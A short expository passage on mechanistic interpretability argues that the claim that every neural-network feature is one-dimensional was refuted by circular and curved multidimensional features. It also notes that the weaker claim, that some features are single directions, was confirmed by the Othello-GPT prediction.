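The claim that every feature is one-dimensional failed. Elhage and colleagues had stated it two years before the circles were reported, and clearly enough that an irreducible multidimensional feature would contradict it. The days of the week are a weaker counterexample than they seemed in 2024, but the circles for addition and the curves for counting are harder to explain away. Circles, curves and onions could not have refuted the weaker claim that some features are single directions. The best advance test of that claim is still the prediction about Othello-GPT, which was confirmed.
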